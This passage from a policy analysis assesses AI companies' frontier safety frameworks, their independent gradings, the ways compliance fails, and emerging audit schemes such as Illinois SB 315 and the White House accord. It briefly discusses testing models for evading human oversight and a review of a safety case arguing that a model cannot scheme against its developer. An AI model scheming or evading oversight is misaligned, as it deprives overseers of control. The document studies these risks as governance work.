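It is unclear whether Google assessed Argon before its first external release or relied on an exception in its framework. Under the framework, Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment, but it may skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers. Argon's first users were trusted, but Google's chief AI architect said they would get the model without its cyber guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet*. A report published in October can describe tests from September, so the publication date doesn't show when Google ran the tests.

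Google disclosed a great deal about Argon, publishing a 217-page safety report and a 14-page model card. Google writes in the report's executive summary, quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological information, or the tracked level for evading human oversight.

"Approaching" is an awkward word here because Google's framework requires a safety case for a model that Google treats as having reached a critical level, but only a response plan for one that has reached just the alert threshold. An assessor therefore has to check the detailed chapters to see which procedure Google followed. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the report's length but often could not tell what its scores meant. He also noticed that Google compared Argon sometimes with one older model and sometimes with another, so that Argon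 always came out ahead.

Google lists what it changed in version 3.1 of its framework but gives few reasons for the changes, and this was the first version it published without a press release, according to the GovAI critique.

### Who has published a framework

Anthropic piloted the first such policy in September 2023. A year later, only four companies had published one, and another 13 had promised to do so before the Paris summit, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Several of the 13, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published theirs in February 2025, just before or during the summit. xAI had published only a draft by the deadline, and replaced it in August.

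METR counted twelve published policies in 2025. Ten came from the original 16 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two came from Magic and Nvidia, which signed later. Six original signatories were missing from the list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

On that count, 10 of the 16 companies kept the central promise, some of them late. This is a better record than most voluntary agreements have, but the companies that did not publish faced no formal consequence. The count is also becoming less useful as a measure of goodwill, because California has required large frontier developers to publish a framework since January 2026. An assessor should record whether a company published before or after the law required it to.

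### How independent graders mark the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Lily Stelling and colleagues, is the most detailed comparison of the texts. They graded all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing that process.

In the December 2025 edition, scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Hardly any company had set a numerical limit on risk, named the capability at which it would pause development, or looked systematically for unknown risks.

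These low scores are partly a result of the scoring criteria. Aviation regulators can use decades of accident data to set a numerical limit, while AI developers have very little such data. A company could therefore lose marks for declining to state a number it had no sound way to calculate. But a company does not need accident data to name the capability that would make it pause, so the low marks on that criterion are harder to excuse.

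SaferAI, which also produced the study by Stelling and colleagues, publishes ratings of companies' risk management. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22% and Google DeepMind 20%, as Time magazine reported. The ratings and the study use much the same approach, so their agreement does not independently confirm either one.

The Future of Life Institute grades developers' conduct as well as their documents. Its December 2025 index gave eight companies overall grades from C+ (Anthropic and OpenAI) to D− (Alibaba Cloud). The institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) covers one part of the index. For each developer, it lists the tests the company disclosed, the outside organisations that supplied them, how testers got the best performance from the model, and the human baselines. Anthropic's entry, for example, includes a virology test from the biosecurity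 group SecureBio and a check on whether a model could evade the screening of DNA orders.

The graders disagree about Google DeepMind. SaferAI placed it just below Meta, while the Future of Life Institute gave it a C and Meta a D. This is probably mainly because a company can test its models thoroughly and still have a vague framework. Google also replaced its framework in September 2025, between the two gradings, so some of the difference could reflect a real improvement. Neither result applies to version 3.1 of the framework, which came out later.

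Each method can produce misleading grades. A grader who reads only the framework will reward a company that writes a good policy and ignores it. The institute's broader index depends on what companies disclose, so a careful but secretive company will tend to look worse than it is. The institute also campaigns for stricter limits on AI, which doesn't make its grades wrong but is a reason to check the evidence behind a grade before using it.

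*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* proposed a more balanced approach in 2024. Graders would mark each framework from A to F on whether it would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders could tell if the company is following it. None of the gradings above is a good measure of whether a company is likely to follow its framework, because most of the evidence is inside the companies.

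### How compliance goes wrong

Vague thresholds, like Google's for cyberattacks, are the most common failure. They also make the other failures harder to detect, because nobody can prove that a company has crossed or changed a threshold that was never clearly defined.

A developer can move a threshold openly by rewriting its framework, as Anthropic did in 2026 with its pledge to pause. It can also apply the same text differently. Google's critical levels have a fixed baseline, but Google may consider rivals' models when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A model that exceeds the threshold by as much as before could therefore become acceptable because a competitor had released a similar one with few safeguards.

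Google may also raise an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is sensible when the original threshold was too low, but it becomes a problem if the company keeps raising the threshold as its models approach the critical level.

An assessor can check for this by comparing old versions of the framework with the results for each model. Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, according to its February 2026 model card, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Gemini 3 Pro had already reached the same alert threshold. Google then revised its framework in April, and by October it could not rule out that Argon was approaching the critical level. The list of changes for April includes tighter security for that level but no change to its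 definition. Because Google wrote the list, an assessor should still compare the two versions of the framework directly.

Observers can easily confuse late testing with late reporting. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report, which Fortune (2025) described as an apparent violation of promises Google had made in Seoul and elsewhere. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was coming. A six-page model card appeared some weeks later, and Fortune reported that the governance expert Kevin Bankston called its information on safety evaluations "meager". Google denied breaking its commitments.

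On this evidence, an assessor should mark the timing of the tests as "not shown" and the disclosure as "partly met". Google may well have kept its promise under clause I, but people were already using the model while nobody outside the company could check. The 217 pages on Argon are a clear improvement, though most also appeared after the first customers had access.

Another recurring weakness is that developers usually choose their own evaluators and often pay them. An evaluator that hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient, as does a national institute that depends on the company for access. The developer may also decide what the evaluator can publish.

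The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes robustness assessments in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). In these assessments, outsiders test a model using methods they choose themselves. This provides more independent evidence than rerunning the developer's tests, because a flaw in the developer's method won't carry over.

Outsiders can also examine a developer's reasoning if the developer publishes it. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's safety case, its argument that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against its developer's wishes. They found the argument unusually explicit about its structure and some of the ways it could fail. They advise reviewers to ask which decision a safety case is meant to support. Without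 knowing this, a reviewer can find a gap in the argument but can't tell whether the gap should have stopped a release.

### The outside checks now being built

By late 2026, lawmakers and companies were setting up several new kinds of outside checks. The value of these checks depends on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see and what happens after a bad finding.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits of frontier developers from 2028. A legal duty goes much further than the Seoul commitments, because a company cannot stop inviting auditors when the results become embarrassing. But a developer can release several models between annual audits. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* has entries for five successive Gemini models, from 3.5 Flash to 4 Argon, dated between May and October 2026. Google then announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, two weeks after what it called Argon's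 launch, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity*. An annual auditor would therefore examine many release decisions after customers had moved on to newer models.

Annual audits are better suited to checking procedures than to stopping a particular model. An auditor could check whether the test records for five of the past year's releases were complete before each release date. This would answer the timing question that outsiders cannot settle for Argon. The auditor would need to see internal records, including those for models the company never released. If developers hire their own auditors under the Illinois law, as companies do for financial audits, a regulator should at least be able to reject an auditor and read the full report.

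California's AB 1405 regulates auditors through a state register. A register can help exclude unqualified firms and those with conflicts of interest, and the state could remove auditors that did poor work. But a register does not by itself require developers to undergo audits or give auditors access to models. It would be most useful alongside a law like the one in Illinois, especially if a public body assigned auditors from the register instead of letting developers choose them.

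The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a set of voluntary promises by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. A board committee could make a difference inside a company because directors who have received a bad audit in writing can't easily claim ignorance later. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but nobody can enforce it in court. A company could therefore ignore a bad finding, and the public might not find out unless the auditor was free to publish it.

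Evaluators embedded in a developer get the closest view of its work. According to the news agency ANI, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic in September 2026 to letting third-party evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Under one of the agreements OpenAI has since signed, Apollo Research will assess how models have behaved during internal use, which outsiders could not establish from a model report.

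The same companies choose the evaluators and can presumably let the agreements lapse. An embedded evaluator also works alongside the people it assesses and may come to share their assumptions. An assessor should ask to see the contract and check whether it lets the evaluator publish without the company's approval, gives the evaluator access to models before the company uses them internally, and requires the company to delay a release after a serious finding. If it does none of these, the evaluator is closer to a consultant than to an auditor.

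| Check | Who chooses the assessor | Legal obligation | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Depends on how the state applies the law | Yes, from 2028 | Annual audits come after most release decisions |
| California AB 1405 | The state keeps the register | No general duty to undergo an audit | A register gives no access to models |
| White House accord | Probably each company | None | Nobody can enforce it |
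| Embedded evaluators | The developer | None, beyond the contract | The developer can let the arrangement end |

The usual remedy for conflicts of interest is to separate the roles. The Federation of American Scientists suggests FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, as a model for classified AI testing. Under this model, outside assessors report their findings and a government agency makes the final decision. The same division could work for audits of safety frameworks. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign auditors from a register. This would cost more and take longer than letting companies hire their own evaluators, but developers would no longer choose and pay the people who check them.
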